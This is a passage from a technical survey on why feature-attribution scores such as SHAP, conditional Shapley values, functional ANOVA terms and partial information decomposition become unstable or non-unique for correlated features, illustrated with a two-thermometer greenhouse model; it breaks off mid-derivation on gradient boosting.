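In the greenhouse, let growth equal $f_0$ exactly. The mean squared error of $f_\alpha$ is then $2\alpha^2\delta^2$, so the model belongs to the Rashomon set whenever

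$$|\alpha| \le \frac{\sqrt{\tau/2}}{\delta}.$$

For a tolerance of 0.01, which is at most 0.25% of the variance of growth, $\alpha$ can range from −7.1 to 7.1, so the coefficient of the first thermometer can range from −6.1 to 8.1. With less accurate thermometers ($\delta = 0.1$), this coefficient ranges only from 0.3 to 1.7.

More data can narrow this range, although it could not for the perfectly circular tumours. If growth also has random variation with a standard deviation of 0.5, a regression on $n$ days estimates $\alpha$ with a standard error of about $35/\sqrt n$. Reducing that error to 0.5 takes 5,000 days of data. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) describes earlier work in which explanations within a Rashomon set similarly became more stable as the training data grew.

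Two models with equal loss can make different predictions, since they can make the same number of errors on different people. If they predict different outcomes for one person, efficiency alone forces their scores to differ. The greenhouse models are a harder case because they agree on nearly every prediction. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) also compares only models whose predictions agree, and links the remaining disagreement in their scores to the class of model.

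### Instability of marginal scores

Miroshnikov and colleagues treat an attribution method as an operator, a rule that turns a model into a set of scores. They measure the distance between two models by how much their predictions differ on the data:

$$\|f - g\|_{L^2(P_X)} = \sqrt{\mathbb E\big[(f(X) - g(X))^2\big]},$$

where $P_X$ is the joint distribution of the features. An operator is bounded if some constant $C$ guarantees that the scores of two models never differ by more than $C$ times the distance between the models.

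The real and mixed rows on which marginal attribution evaluates a model follow the distribution

$$\widetilde P_X = \frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{S} P_{X_S} \otimes P_{X_{\bar S}},$$

where $\otimes$ means that the two parts come from independent draws. With two features, half the weight falls on real rows and half on mixed ones. Miroshnikov and colleagues prove that marginal scores are bounded if $\widetilde P_X$ replaces $P_X$ in the distance. But $f_0$ and $f_1$ are far apart by that measure. On rows that pair thermometer readings from different days, their predictions typically differ by 1.4, a hundred times more than on real rows.

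Their Theorem 3.3 covers the case where the distance between models depends only on real data. Marginal scores are then well defined if $\widetilde P_X \ll P_X$, meaning that mixing never produces combinations that have probability zero in the data. If mixing produces such combinations, some models agree on the data but differ on the mixed rows. In that case, the scores are well defined only if every model that always outputs zero on the data gets zero scores.

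One of their examples shows how this fails. Suppose the thermometers never differ by more than 2 degrees, and an alarm outputs 1 if the first reads between 10 and 15 degrees while the second reads between 25 and 30. The alarm never goes off on real data, so its outputs there match those of a program that always outputs 0. If 20% of each thermometer's readings fall in its range, then on a day when both read about 12 degrees, the alarm's marginal scores are 0.1 for the first thermometer and −0.1 for the second. The program that always outputs 0 gives both thermometers a score of 0.

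Even if the scores are well defined, the operator is unbounded if some pair of features satisfies

$$\sup_{A,B}\; \frac{P(X_i \in A)\,P(X_j \in B)}{P(X_i \in A,\, X_j \in B)}\,\big[P(X_i \in A) + P(X_j \in B)\big] = \infty,$$

where $A$ and $B$ run over all ranges of values that occur together with positive probability. The fraction compares how often a combination appears in mixed rows with how often it appears in real ones. The theorem also requires positive weights on all sets of features, which the Shapley value has.

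Two normally distributed features satisfy this condition at any nonzero correlation, however weak. Let $A$ be a range around the average of one feature and $B$ a range of extreme values of the other. As $B$ becomes more extreme, the share of rows in $B$ that are also in $A$ stays the same for mixed rows but approaches zero for real rows. At weak correlation, however, only models that behave strangely in such rare regions cause this problem. For linear models of two standardised features with correlation $\rho$, marginal scores can change by at most $1/\sqrt{1-|\rho|}$ times the change in predictions. This factor is 1.4 at a correlation of 0.5, 3.2 at 0.9 and 100 for the two thermometers.

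Another of their examples, the model $f(x) = (x_1 - x_2)/\sqrt\delta$, reaches this limit. With $\delta = 0.01$, it multiplies the difference between the thermometer readings by 10. For readings of 1.01 and 0.99, it outputs 0.2, but the marginal scores are 10.1 and −9.9. As $\delta$ shrinks, the scores grow without bound even though the typical output goes to zero.

### The bound for conditional scores

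For conditional Shapley values, Miroshnikov and colleagues prove that

$$\|\phi(f) - \phi(g)\| \le \|f - g\|_{L^2(P_X)},$$

where $\phi(f)$ is the vector of all feature scores and both sides are root-mean-square averages over the data. Models with the same predictions therefore have the same conditional scores. If the outcome equals $f(X)$ plus noise that is independent of the features, the conditional scores of the model also equal those of the outcome itself. This is a real advantage for someone who wants to learn about plant growth from a model and doesn't care which of several equivalent formulas the software found.

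The drawback is that conditional scores cannot distinguish between those formulas, so the thermometer that $f_1$ ignores still scores 0.99. Near-copies of a feature also share its credit, as they did under Integrated Gradients. Miroshnikov and colleagues warn that this can push useful features to the bottom of a ranking, below independent features that matter less.

The guarantee applies to exact conditional scores, and Miroshnikov and colleagues knew of no rigorous error bounds for the usual approximations. It also holds only on average, so scores can still differ a lot for an unusual case on which two otherwise similar models disagree.

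### The Attribution Impossibility

Caraker and colleagues, three independent researchers whose paper is a preprint from May 2026, prove a result about rankings. They write $\varphi_j(f)$ for the global importance of feature $j$ in model $f$, for instance its average absolute SHAP value, and define three properties a ranking might have:

- It is *faithful* to a model if it places $j$ above $k$ whenever $\varphi_j(f) > \varphi_k(f)$.
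- It is *stable* if the same ranking applies to every model that training might produce.
- It is *complete* if it places one feature above the other in every pair. (This has nothing to do with completeness in the sense of efficiency.)

The theorem is that no ranking has all three properties if the class of models has the "Rashomon property". A class has this property if, for any two features in a correlated group, the first is more important in one model and the second is more important in another.

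The greenhouse models illustrate the proof. By marginal scores, the first thermometer is about three times as important as the second in $f_{0.5}$, and the reverse is true in $f_{-0.5}$. A complete ranking must put one thermometer above the other, and a stable ranking must keep that order for both models. The ranking is therefore unfaithful to $f_{-0.5}$ if it puts the first thermometer higher, and to $f_{0.5}$ if it puts the second higher.

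The contradiction arises even without completeness. Faithfulness to $f_{0.5}$ requires ranking the first thermometer on top, and faithfulness to $f_{-0.5}$ requires ranking the second on top, so no single ranking can satisfy both. A tie is unfaithful to both models under the paper's definition. Giving up completeness alone therefore does not resolve the conflict, contrary to the slogan "pick two". The slogan becomes correct if faithfulness only requires that a ranking never place a feature above one that the model relies on more, because a tie is then faithful to both models.

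The theorem also does not depend on how large the differences are. The models $f_{0.01}$ and $f_{-0.01}$ are enough for it to apply, although their coefficients for the two thermometers are 1.01 and 0.99 in the first model and 0.99 and 1.01 in the second. Most analysts would call the two thermometers tied in both models.

### When both orders occur

Caraker and colleagues derive the Rashomon property from symmetry. Two features are exchangeable if swapping their columns leaves the joint distribution of all features and the outcome unchanged. If a model in the Rashomon set gives two exchangeable features unequal importance, swapping those inputs produces a model with the same expected loss and the opposite ranking. This new model is also in the Rashomon set, provided the class of models contains it. The two thermometers are exchangeable because they are equally accurate and growth depends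 on both in the same way.

Correlated features are often not exchangeable. Suppose a health outcome depends on BMI but not on weight, with a correlation of 0.9 between them. For linear models of standardised features with true coefficients $\beta_1 > \beta_2 \ge 0$, reversing the order of importance raises the mean squared error by more than

$$\tfrac12(1-\rho)(\beta_1 - \beta_2)^2.$$

With coefficients of 1 and 0, this threshold is 5% of the variance that BMI explains. An analyst who accepts only models within 1% of the best will never see weight ranked first. At a correlation of 0.99, the threshold falls to 0.5%, and the same analyst may see either order. The Rashomon property therefore depends on the correlation, the tolerance and the difference between the true effects.

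The preprint makes the stronger claim that each order has a probability of one half for any positive correlation, provided training is random and treats features alike. The proof also requires the features to be exchangeable. Otherwise, linear regressions on large samples would rank BMI above weight almost every time. Finally, the proof relies on the claim that exact ties never happen, which the researchers support with an argument they call informal.

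Even with exchangeable features, the probability of one-half applies when both the data and the random seed are redrawn. In a fixed dataset, one thermometer will usually track growth slightly better than the other, and a deterministic training method will rank them in the same order every time. How often a new seed alone reverses a ranking has to be measured by experiment.

The symmetry argument also relies on importance being global, because swapping two inputs swaps their values. It applies to the explanation of a single prediction only if the two values are equal. The contradiction itself, however, arises for a single prediction whenever two models rank its features differently.

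The main theorem assumes only the Rashomon property, but the paper's numerical results need further assumptions. For gradient boosting, which builds a sequence of decision trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones, the paper derives that the favoured feature of a correlated pair gets $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times the importance of the other. The derivation assumes that importance is proportional to the number of times the trees split on a feature, and it takes the formulas for these split counts as axioms. At a correlation of $\rho = 0.9$, the formula predicts a ratio of 5.3, but the paper's simulations gave ratios between 1.3 and 2.5. The paper describes the formula as an order-of-magnitude prediction.

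Lasso regression can keep more than one feature from a correlated group, contrary to the claim that it keeps exactly one whatever the correlation. Suppose two exchangeable features with correlation $\rho$ each have a true coefficient of 1. With a moderate penalty weight $\lambda$ and a loss of half the mean squared error, Lasso in large samples keeps both features and gives each the coefficient $1 - \lambda/(1+\rho)$.

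Caraker and colleagues checked their results in Lean, a program that verifies proofs step by step. This confirms that the conclusions follow from the formal assumptions, but not that real models satisfy those assumptions.

The preprint extends the impossibility to conditional scores for features with equal causal effects and symmetric causal roles. This result is compatible with the bound of Miroshnikov and colleagues. If two models' predictions typically differ by $d$ and the models rank two features in opposite orders, the bound limits the gap between the features' root-mean-square conditional scores to $\sqrt2\,d$ in either model. For $f_0$ and $f_1$ that limit is 0.02, while the scores are around 1. Conditional rankings can therefore flip between models with such similar predictions, but only for nearly tied features.

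### One deployed model

A natural objection to these results is that a bank uses one model, not a Rashomon set. If that model is $f_1$, its marginal scores are $(2x_1, 0, x_3)$, and the scores of other models the bank could have trained are irrelevant to a customer whom $f_1$ rejected. Two auditors who apply the same value function to the same trained model will get the same scores, apart from estimation error.

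Caraker and colleagues largely accept this. They write that their result is "not a criticism of SHAP" and distinguish explaining a particular model from explaining what a class of models learns from the data. For debugging a deployed model, they recommend reporting that model's own scores with a warning about instability. Their claim that two fairness audits can reach opposite conclusions with probability one half therefore applies to auditors who each train their own copy of the model.

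The reply is convincing for questions about the program itself, such as what happens if a thermometer fails. It doesn't help a researcher who uses the scores to decide which of two correlated genes to study, because the decision may depend on an accident of training. It is also little help to a bank that retrains its model every month and has to explain why the main reason for rejecting similar customers has changed. Miroshnikov and colleagues, who worked at the American lender Discover Financial Services, give periodic retraining as one of their reasons for studying stability.

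### Equal scores for opposite behaviour

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a different result, which later work has sometimes confused with the problem of correlated features. Its theorem is about what users can infer from scores that satisfy completeness and linearity. Caraker and colleagues misreport the theorem as a proof that these two properties cannot coexist, but the paper shows that marginal SHAP has both, as does Integrated Gradients under mild smoothness conditions.

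Completeness here means efficiency. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's score depends only on its own function. For such a model, the two properties together fix the score:

$$\phi_j = f_j(x_j) - \mathbb E[f_j(X_j)].$$

A user wants to know how the model responds when feature $j$ moves within some distance of its present value, and has two possible behaviours in mind. The output might rise with the feature, for example, or it might fall. The theorem states that no test based only on the scores can beat random guessing across all models with those behaviours. In the usual terms for tests,

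$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity},$$

where both are worst-case values over the models considered. A coin flip, with 50% for each, already reaches this limit.

The result requires some of the baseline data to lie outside the neighbourhood that the user asks about. It also requires a class of models, such as ordinary neural networks, that is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that neighbourhood with a piecewise linear function outside it.

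Let $f$ be a model with a single feature $X$, uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, whose present value is 0. The score is $f(0)$ minus the average of $f$. If $f$ rises at 0, its mirror image $f(-x)$ falls there, but both models have the same value at 0 and the same average, so they get the same score. Changing $f$ far from 0, and its mirror image to match, shifts their average and can give them any shared score. A positive score therefore does not imply that increasing the feature will increase the output, and a model can still depend on a feature whose score is zero.

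This example has only one feature, so correlation cannot affect it. The general proof also builds its models from functions of single features, so the scores depend only on each feature's own distribution. The theorem therefore holds for both independent and dependent features. It covers marginal SHAP but not conditional SHAP, which lacks the linearity property. In the BMI model, for example, conditional SHAP gives weight credit even though weight's own function is zero. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional SHAP but leave it to future work.

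Unlike the greenhouse models, the rising model and its mirror image in this theorem make different predictions from each other on ordinary data, so they are easy to tell apart with a test set. They show that scores leave out much of a model's behaviour, while the greenhouse models show that behaviour on the data does not determine marginal scores.

A worst-case theorem could still be harmless in practice if the bad cases were rare. Bilodeau and colleagues address this with a very simple class of models, $f(x) = ax^2 - x$ at $x = 1$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. If the baseline data have a mean of zero and a mean square between ½ and 1, the sign of the score disagrees with the slope of the model for 29% to 31% of the draws. (The proposition in the paper omits the zero mean, but its proof uses it.)

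They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. They tested whether scores could predict whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all of these tests. Gradients and two other local methods did much better on some of the tables, but no method did well on images.

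Their alternative is to evaluate the model at many inputs near the case being explained. For ten features and a model whose output cannot change too abruptly, they calculate that about 20,000 evaluations would detect a relevant sensitivity more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. However, strong dependence between features limits what the results mean. Changing one greenhouse thermometer's reading by 0.2 while the other stays fixed makes the gap between them 14 times its usual size, so the test would describe the model's response to a broken thermometer rather than to a warmer day.

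## Decompositions that separate shared from individual contributions

Attribution methods report one number per feature, so any credit that two features share must go to one of them or be split. Decompositions with separate terms for shared and individual contributions avoid this. Functional ANOVA expresses a model's output as main effects of single features plus interactions. Partial information decomposition divides the information that features carry about an outcome into unique, redundant and synergistic parts. Either method could settle many of the disagreements between attribution methods if it had one correct answer for dependent features.

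### Main effects and interactions

For two features, functional ANOVA (short for analysis of variance) has four terms:

$$f(x) = f_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + f_{12}(x_1, x_2).$$

The constant $f_0$ is the average output, $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the main effects, and $f_{12}$ is the interaction. With more features, there is one term for every subset. A further rule has to determine the terms, because otherwise one could move any part of $f_1$ into $f_{12}$.

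For independent features, the standard rule sets $f_1(x_1) = \mathbb E[f(X) \mid X_1 = x_1] - f_0$, defines $f_2$ the same way, and assigns the remainder to $f_{12}$. Wassily Hoeffding showed in 1948 that these terms are orthogonal, meaning that the product of any two terms averages zero. Their variances therefore add up to the variance of the output.

For the model $f = x_1 x_2$ with independent features and means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, the main effect of the first feature is $\mu_2(x_1 - \mu_1)$ and the interaction is $(x_1 - \mu_1)(x_2 - \mu_2)$. Adding half the interaction to the main effect gives $\tfrac12(x_1 - \mu_1)(x_2 + \mu_2)$, which is the feature's Shapley value. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) notes that whenever features are independent, a feature's SHAP score is its main effect in the functional ANOVA plus an equal share of each interaction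 that includes it.

Now suppose $x_1 = x_2$ in every row, with mean zero, and the model is $f = x_1$. As with the circular tumours, one can assign the whole function to either feature or divide it between them in any proportion, without needing an interaction. Hoeffding's formulas nevertheless produce a large interaction, even though the model uses only one input. Each feature predicts the output perfectly, so each main effect equals $x_1$, and the interaction must be $-x_1$ to cancel the double count.

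### A weaker rule for dependent features

Charles Stone (1994) and Giles Hooker (2007) developed a version for dependent features that requires only hierarchical orthogonality. An interaction must be orthogonal to every function of a smaller subset of its own features, so $f_{12}$ cannot contain anything that $x_1$ or $x_2$ could explain alone. But the two main effects may correlate with each other.

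Under this rule, the BMI model $f = x_1$ has the main effect $x_1$ for BMI and none for weight, at any correlation below 1. The unused feature gets no credit, as in marginal attribution. But the terms depend only on the model's outputs for real data, an advantage shared with conditional attribution, so the thermometer alarm that never goes off is treated as the zero function.

The product $f = x_1 x_2$ shows what changes under dependence. If both features are standard normal with correlation $\rho$, the hierarchically orthogonal terms are $f_0 = \rho$ and

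$$f_1 = \frac{\rho}{1+\rho^2}\,(x_1^2 - 1), \qquad f_2 = \frac{\rho}{1+\rho^2}\,(x_2^2 - 1),$$

with the remainder in $f_{12}$. At $\rho = 0$ the whole product is an interaction. At $\rho = 0.9$ the interaction accounts for only 1.1% of the output's variance, because the product of two nearly equal numbers is close to the average of their squares. Whether this model "has an interaction" thus depends on the data as well as the formula.

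Splitting the interaction equally again gives one score per feature. For a patient with $x_1 = 1.5$, $x_2 = 1$ and $\rho = 0.9$, the results differ from both kinds of Shapley score:

| Method | First feature | Second feature |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal Shapley value | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Conditional Shapley value | 0.86 | −0.26 |
| Hierarchically orthogonal terms | 0.61 | −0.01 |

All three rows add up to 0.6, the output minus its average. The decomposition is unique once the analyst assumes hierarchical orthogonality, but that assumption is a choice, like the choice of a value function.

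### Conditions for a unique decomposition

Chastaing, Gamboa and Prieur (2011), in *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables*, proved that the decomposition exists and is unique for every function with finite variance if some constant $M > 0$ satisfies

$$p(x) \;\ge\; M\, p_S(x_S)\, p_{\bar S}(x_{\bar S})$$

for every way of dividing the features into two groups. Here $p$ is the joint density and $p_S$ the density of the features in $S$. The product on the right is the density of the mixed rows that marginal attribution creates. The condition therefore requires every mixed combination to occur in real data at least $M$ times as often as in mixed rows. It also makes marginal scores bounded in the sense of Miroshnikov and colleagues, because models that agree closely on real rows cannot then differ much on mixed ones.

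A joint density that stays between two positive constants meets this condition, but the density of two correlated normal features does not, for the same reason that their marginal scores are unbounded. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the product example above has a unique decomposition.

*Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs* (Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues, 2023) covers such cases with two weaker assumptions. The first, "non-perfect functional dependence", requires that anything two sets of features each determine exactly must be determined by the features they share. This excludes a perimeter calculated from a radius and Kumar and colleagues' column $X_3 = X_1 X_2$. It also excludes less obvious cases. For example, a postcode and a telephone area code might each determine a customer's region, although neither determines the other. Any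 effect of region could then be attributed to either feature.

The second assumption, "non-degenerate stochastic dependence", rules out features that come arbitrarily close to determining each other. Il Idrissi and colleagues require a matrix of correlations between all subsets of features to be positive definite. Each entry is the highest correlation that transformations of the two subsets can reach after removing what the subsets have in common. For two features that share nothing exactly, the condition requires only that their maximal correlation be below 1. For normal features with correlation $\rho$, the maximal correlation is $|\rho|$, so all imperfectly correlated pairs qualify.

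A transcript that software computes from a recording violates the first assumption because it is an exact function of the audio. We can therefore assign an effect of the words to the audio term or the text term without changing the model's output on any real call.

Ferrere and colleagues make the decomposition explicit, at the price of a stricter assumption. The features must fill a box, which they scale to $[-1,1]^d$, and the joint density must be bounded above and away from zero. Each term $f_S$ is then a weighted sum of building blocks

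$$\xi_S(x) \;\propto\; \frac{\prod_{j \in S} \phi_{m_j}(x_j)}{p_S(x_S)},$$

where $\phi_m$ is the Legendre polynomial of degree $m \ge 1$, a standard polynomial whose integral from −1 to 1 is zero. The division by $p_S$ produces the hierarchical orthogonality. To average $\xi_S$ times a function of fewer features, one multiplies by the density and integrates. The density cancels the denominator, and the integral over any feature missing from the smaller set is zero.

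They prove that these blocks form a Riesz basis, so every function with finite variance has exactly one set of coefficients, and small changes in the function cause limited changes in the coefficients. An analyst can then estimate the decomposition by least squares. On six datasets and up to four kinds of model, main effects and pairwise interactions reproduced at least 85% of the variance of the model's predictions.

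Their test with known answers involves only weak dependence. Its three features have density $\tfrac18\big(1 + \rho(x_1x_2 + x_1x_3 + x_2x_3)\big)$, so the correlation between any two is $\rho/3$, which stays below one third because $\rho$ must be below 1. All the methods they compared correctly gave the unused third feature a contribution near zero, but this is much easier at such correlations than when features nearly duplicate each other.

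### Unique but unstable

The greenhouse models show why uniqueness may help little in practice. Each model is already a sum of main effects, so its unique decomposition is its own three terms. The models at $\alpha = 0$ and $\alpha = 1$ make nearly identical predictions, but the thermometers' main effects are $x_1$ and $x_2$ in the first and $2x_1$ and 0 in the second. An analyst who estimates the decomposition from slightly noisy outputs could obtain either set of main effects.

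For main effects of two features with maximal correlation $r$, a change in the output can change the terms by up to $1/\sqrt{1-r}$ times as much. The same factor limits how much the marginal scores of linear models can change. At $r = 1$ there is no limit, and the terms are no longer unique.

The general guarantee of Chastaing and colleagues is looser still. They show that the mean squares of the $k$ terms add up to at most $1/\delta^{k-1}$ times the mean square of the function, where $\delta = 1 - \sqrt{1-M}$. For two features and $M = 0.1$, that factor is about 7,400. This is a worst-case bound, and it weakens quickly as some combinations of features become rare.

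Estimation has the same problem. *L2-Boosting on Generalized Hoeffding Decomposition for Dependent Variables Application to Sensitivity Analysis* (Champion, Chastaing and colleagues, 2013) constructs interaction terms by solving linear equations whose coefficients are the correlations between functions of one feature and functions of the other. With a single linear function per feature, solving these equations can magnify relative errors by a factor of up to $(1+\rho)/(1-\rho)$, which is 19 at a correlation of 0.9 and about 20,000 for the thermometers.

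Summary measures have the same instability. Chastaing and colleagues define a feature's share of the output's variance as the variance of its main effect plus the covariance of that effect with the terms that do not include the feature, all divided by the total variance. These shares and those of the interactions add up to 100%. If we leave out $x_3$, the two thermometers' shares are 50% each at $\alpha = 0$, but about 150% and −50% at $\alpha = 2$.

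### Recombining texts and images

Jack Hessel and Lillian Lee applied the same idea to multimodal models in *Does My Multimodal Model Learn Cross-Modal Interactions?* (2020). They wanted to know whether a model that classifies posts from text and images gains anything from combining the two, or merely adds up separate clues. Their method, EMAP (empirical multimodally-additive function projection), takes $N$ posts with texts $t_i$ and images $v_i$, runs the model on all $N^2$ combinations, and calculates

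$$\hat f(t_i, v_i) = \frac1N\sum_j f(t_i, v_j) + \frac1N\sum_j f(t_j, v_i) - \frac1{N^2}\sum_{j,k} f(t_j, v_k).$$

The first average depends only on the text and the second only on the image. The result is the model's functional ANOVA without the interaction term, calculated as if texts and images were independent. If $\hat f$ classifies the original posts as accurately as $f$, the interactions did not improve accuracy. Hessel and Lee tested seven image-and-text tasks and found that removing the interactions caused little or no loss of accuracy in many cases, even where the full model had beaten simpler additive models.

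Nearly all of the $N^2$ combinations pair a text with the image from another post, so EMAP assumes that the model's outputs for mismatched pairs are meaningful. Suppose half of all posts are positive, text and image always agree, and two models classify every real post correctly. The first model outputs 1 if both text and image are positive and 0 otherwise, while the second outputs 1 if at least one is positive. EMAP turns the first model's outputs of 1 and 0 into 0.75 and −0.25, and the second's into 1.25 and 0.25. These results differ only because the models give different outputs when text and image disagree, which never happens in a real post.

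EMAP is more convincing when accuracy stays the same than when it falls. If accuracy holds up on real posts, then $\hat f$ is itself an additive model that is as accurate as the original. A fall in accuracy shows that this model's additive part, averaged over mismatched pairs, is not enough, but it does not show that the task requires an interaction, because a different additive model might still do well. In the product example, let $x_1$ summarise the text and $x_2$ the image. With many posts, the EMAP of $x_1 x_2$ is zero for every post, so it explains none of the output's variance. But at $\rho = 0.9$ the main effects for dependent features explain 98.9% of that variance on real pairs.

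### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

Partial information decomposition, which Paul Williams and Randall Beer proposed in 2010, describes the joint distribution of the features and an outcome, so it needs no mismatched inputs. It builds on mutual information, $I(X;Y)$, which measures in bits how much learning $X$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$ on average. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

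Two sources $X_1$ and $X_2$ can hold redundant information $R$, which either provides alone; unique information $U_1$ and $U_2$, which only one of them provides; and synergistic information $S$, which requires both. Wollstadt, Schmitt and Wibral (2021), in *A Rigorous Information-Theoretic Definition of Redundancy and Relevancy in Feature Selection*, give measurement noise as an everyday source of synergy. Background noise alone reveals nothing about what a speaker said, but someone who knows the noise can subtract it from a recording. The quantities must satisfy

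$$I(X_1;Y) = R + U_1, \qquad I(X_2;Y) = R + U_2,$$

$$I(X_1,X_2;Y) = R + U_1 + U_2 + S.$$

These are three equations in four unknowns. Data can determine the left-hand sides, but someone has to define one of the four terms.

Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be independent fair bits, and let $Y = X_1 \text{ AND } X_2$, which is 1 only if both are 1. Since $Y$ equals 1 a quarter of the time, its uncertainty is 0.811 bits, and the two inputs together remove all of it. If $X_1 = 0$, then $Y$ must be 0. If $X_1 = 1$, then $Y$ is a fair coin toss. On average 0.5 bits of uncertainty remain, so each input alone provides 0.311 bits. The equations become

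$$U_1 = U_2 = 0.311 - R, \qquad S = 0.189 + R.$$

If redundancy is 0.311 bits, neither input has unique information and synergy is 0.5 bits. If redundancy is 0, each input has 0.311 bits of unique information and synergy is 0.189 bits. Every redundancy value in between also satisfies the equations with no negative terms.

When both inputs are 0, either one is enough to know that $Y = 0$, which suggests redundancy. But the inputs are independent coin tosses, so neither contains any information about the other, which suggests there is none. Van Santen, Rosseel and Marinazzo (2026), in *Between Hi-Fi and MMI*, consider both ends of the range defensible, because the three measured quantities do not determine whether the 0.311 bits in each input are the same information.

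### The BROJA definition

The definition known as BROJA, after the initials of its five authors, starts from decisions. Wollstadt and colleagues summarise the argument: if a source has unique information, someone should be able to exploit it in a decision problem. How well a person can decide from $X_1$ alone depends on how $X_1$ relates to $Y$, and likewise for $X_2$. The unique information should therefore depend only on these two relationships, and not on how $X_1$ and $X_2$ occur together. BROJA considers the set $\Delta_P$ of all joint distributions that preserve both relationships and defines

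$$U_1 = \min_{q \in \Delta_P} I_q(X_1; Y \mid X_2),$$

the least that $X_1$ could add to $X_2$ in any of them.

For the AND example, one such distribution makes the two inputs always equal. With probability ½, both inputs are 0 and $Y = 0$; otherwise, both are 1 and $Y$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Each input keeps its original joint distribution with $Y$, but $X_1$ now adds no information about $Y$ once $X_2$ is known. The minimum is therefore zero, and BROJA gives a redundancy of 0.311 bits and a synergy of 0.5 bits.

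Zhao, Balachandran and colleagues (2025) adopt this definition in *Partial Information Decomposition via Normalizing Flows in Latent Gaussian Distributions* to estimate redundancy between modalities. Redundancy in the BROJA sense does not measure how dependent the sources are. The AND inputs, for example, are independent and still have as much redundancy as possible. Van Santen and colleagues show that for three jointly normal variables, redundancy always equals the smaller of $I(X_1;Y)$ and $I(X_2;Y)$. If the sources correlate with the outcome at 0.6 and 0.4, redundancy is 0.126 bits whether the sources are uncorrelated or correlate with each other at 0.6. Only the synergy changes, from 0.208 to 0.003 bits.

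### Disagreement between definitions

Lyu, Clark and Raviv (2026), in *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition*, compared nine definitions on a small example. With probability ½, both sources and the outcome are 0. Otherwise one source, chosen at random, is 1 and so is the outcome. Each source again provides 0.311 bits alone, and together they provide 1 bit. The nine definitions gave four different answers, in bits:

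| Definitions | Redundant | Unique (each source) | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four, including BROJA | 0.311 | 0 | 0.689 |
| Two, including that of Lyu and colleagues | 0.074 | 0.238 | 0.451 |
| Two others | 0 | 0.311 | 0.377 |
| One other | −0.085 | 0.396 | 0.292 |

Lyu and colleagues object to the first row because a source that equals 1 determines the outcome, while the other source, at 0, does not. They conclude that each source should have some unique information. They also find the third row unconvincing, since both sources reduce the uncertainty in the same way when both are 0. They define redundancy as $I(X_1;X_2)$ in an altered distribution where the sources are independent given the outcome.

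That definition handles duplicated features poorly. Van Santen and colleagues take two identical sources and an outcome that copies them with a 10% error rate. Each source provides 0.531 bits about the outcome, and both together provide the same amount. The formula of Lyu and colleagues counts only 0.320 bits as redundant, which gives each source 0.211 bits of "unique" information even though the two are identical, and makes synergy −0.211 bits.

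Some conclusions do not depend on the definition. If no term may be negative, redundancy must satisfy

$$\max\{0,\; I(X_1;Y) + I(X_2;Y) - I(X_1,X_2;Y)\} \;\le\; R \;\le\; \min\{I(X_1;Y),\, I(X_2;Y)\}.$$

Van Santen and colleagues show that several established definitions keep a fixed order within this range, with BROJA at or near the top. For 800 random distributions, BROJA gave both redundancy and synergy in 91% to 100% of cases, depending on the type of distribution, so finding both in a dataset is no surprise. The difference $R - S$ and the sum $U_1 + S$ are the same under every definition. The sum equals $I(X_1;Y \mid X_2)$, the information that the first source adds once the second is known, and is 0.5 bits in the AND example. Wollstadt and colleagues use this quantity to select features.

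The range shrinks to a single value if one source adds no information to the other. This happens with exact copies, whose information is all redundant and for which functional ANOVA has no unique answer. It also happens when software computes a transcript from a recording. If the transcript provides 0.6 bits about whether a caller is unhappy and the recording provides 0.7, then 0.6 bits are redundant, 0.1 bits are unique to the recording, and there is no synergy. However, these figures describe the information in the inputs, not how a model uses it. A model that reads only the transcript and one that recognises the same words in the audio could produce identical outputs, and would then have the same decomposition.

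With three or more sources, no choice of definitions can satisfy all of the framework's requirements. Lyu and colleagues review an example in which $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent fair bits, $X_3$ is 1 exactly when they differ, and the outcome consists of all three. Any two of the bits are independent and determine the third, so the outcome contains 2 bits of information. Under a common requirement, independent sources have no redundancy about an outcome that consists of just those sources. No two of the three bits can then be redundant, and each contributes a full bit of its own, so the contributions add up to 3 bits instead of 2. Lyu and colleagues also construct a second system with the same terms but a different total, so no formula that uses only the terms can give the correct total for both systems. To divide information among audio, text and video, an analyst would have to give up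 one of the requirements, or merge two of the modalities and compare the result with the third.

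## Retraining experiments on correlated data

The coefficients of the greenhouse models were chosen freely, so they don't show how often ordinary training produces models whose predictions agree but whose importance scores differ. To measure this, researchers train a model repeatedly on the same task and compare the importance rankings. Most of these experiments use gradient boosting, a common method for tabular data.

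### How an early split can favour one feature

Each new decision tree in a boosted model fits the residuals, the errors left by earlier trees. In *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) propose that this sequential fitting concentrates importance on one feature of a correlated group.

In the thermometer example, the first tree splits on whichever reading better separates fast-growing from slow-growing days in the training sample. The readings are almost equal, so the choice is close to arbitrary. If the tree uses the first thermometer, it removes part of the effect of temperature from the residuals, which leaves less for either thermometer to explain. According to the hypothesis, the remainder fits the first thermometer slightly better than the second, so the next tree is more likely to use the first one again. Over hundreds of trees, its small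 lead becomes large. With another random seed, the second thermometer might have taken the lead.

It is harder to explain why the remainder should favour the feature already in use. The researchers illustrate this with linear boosting, which adds a fraction $\eta$ of a one-feature regression at each step. The target is $y = A + \text{noise}$, and $B$ has correlation $\rho$ with $A$. After a first step on $A$, a second step can reduce the squared error by $(1-\eta)^2$ if it uses $A$ and by $\rho^2(1-\eta)^2$ if it uses $B$. The possible reduction is therefore larger for $A$ by a factor of $1/\rho^2$, or 1.23 at $\rho = 0.9$. But this factor was the same before the first step, because the target depends on $A$ alone.

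If both features matter equally, so that $y = (A+B)/2 + \text{noise}$, a first step on $A$ leaves residuals $r$ with

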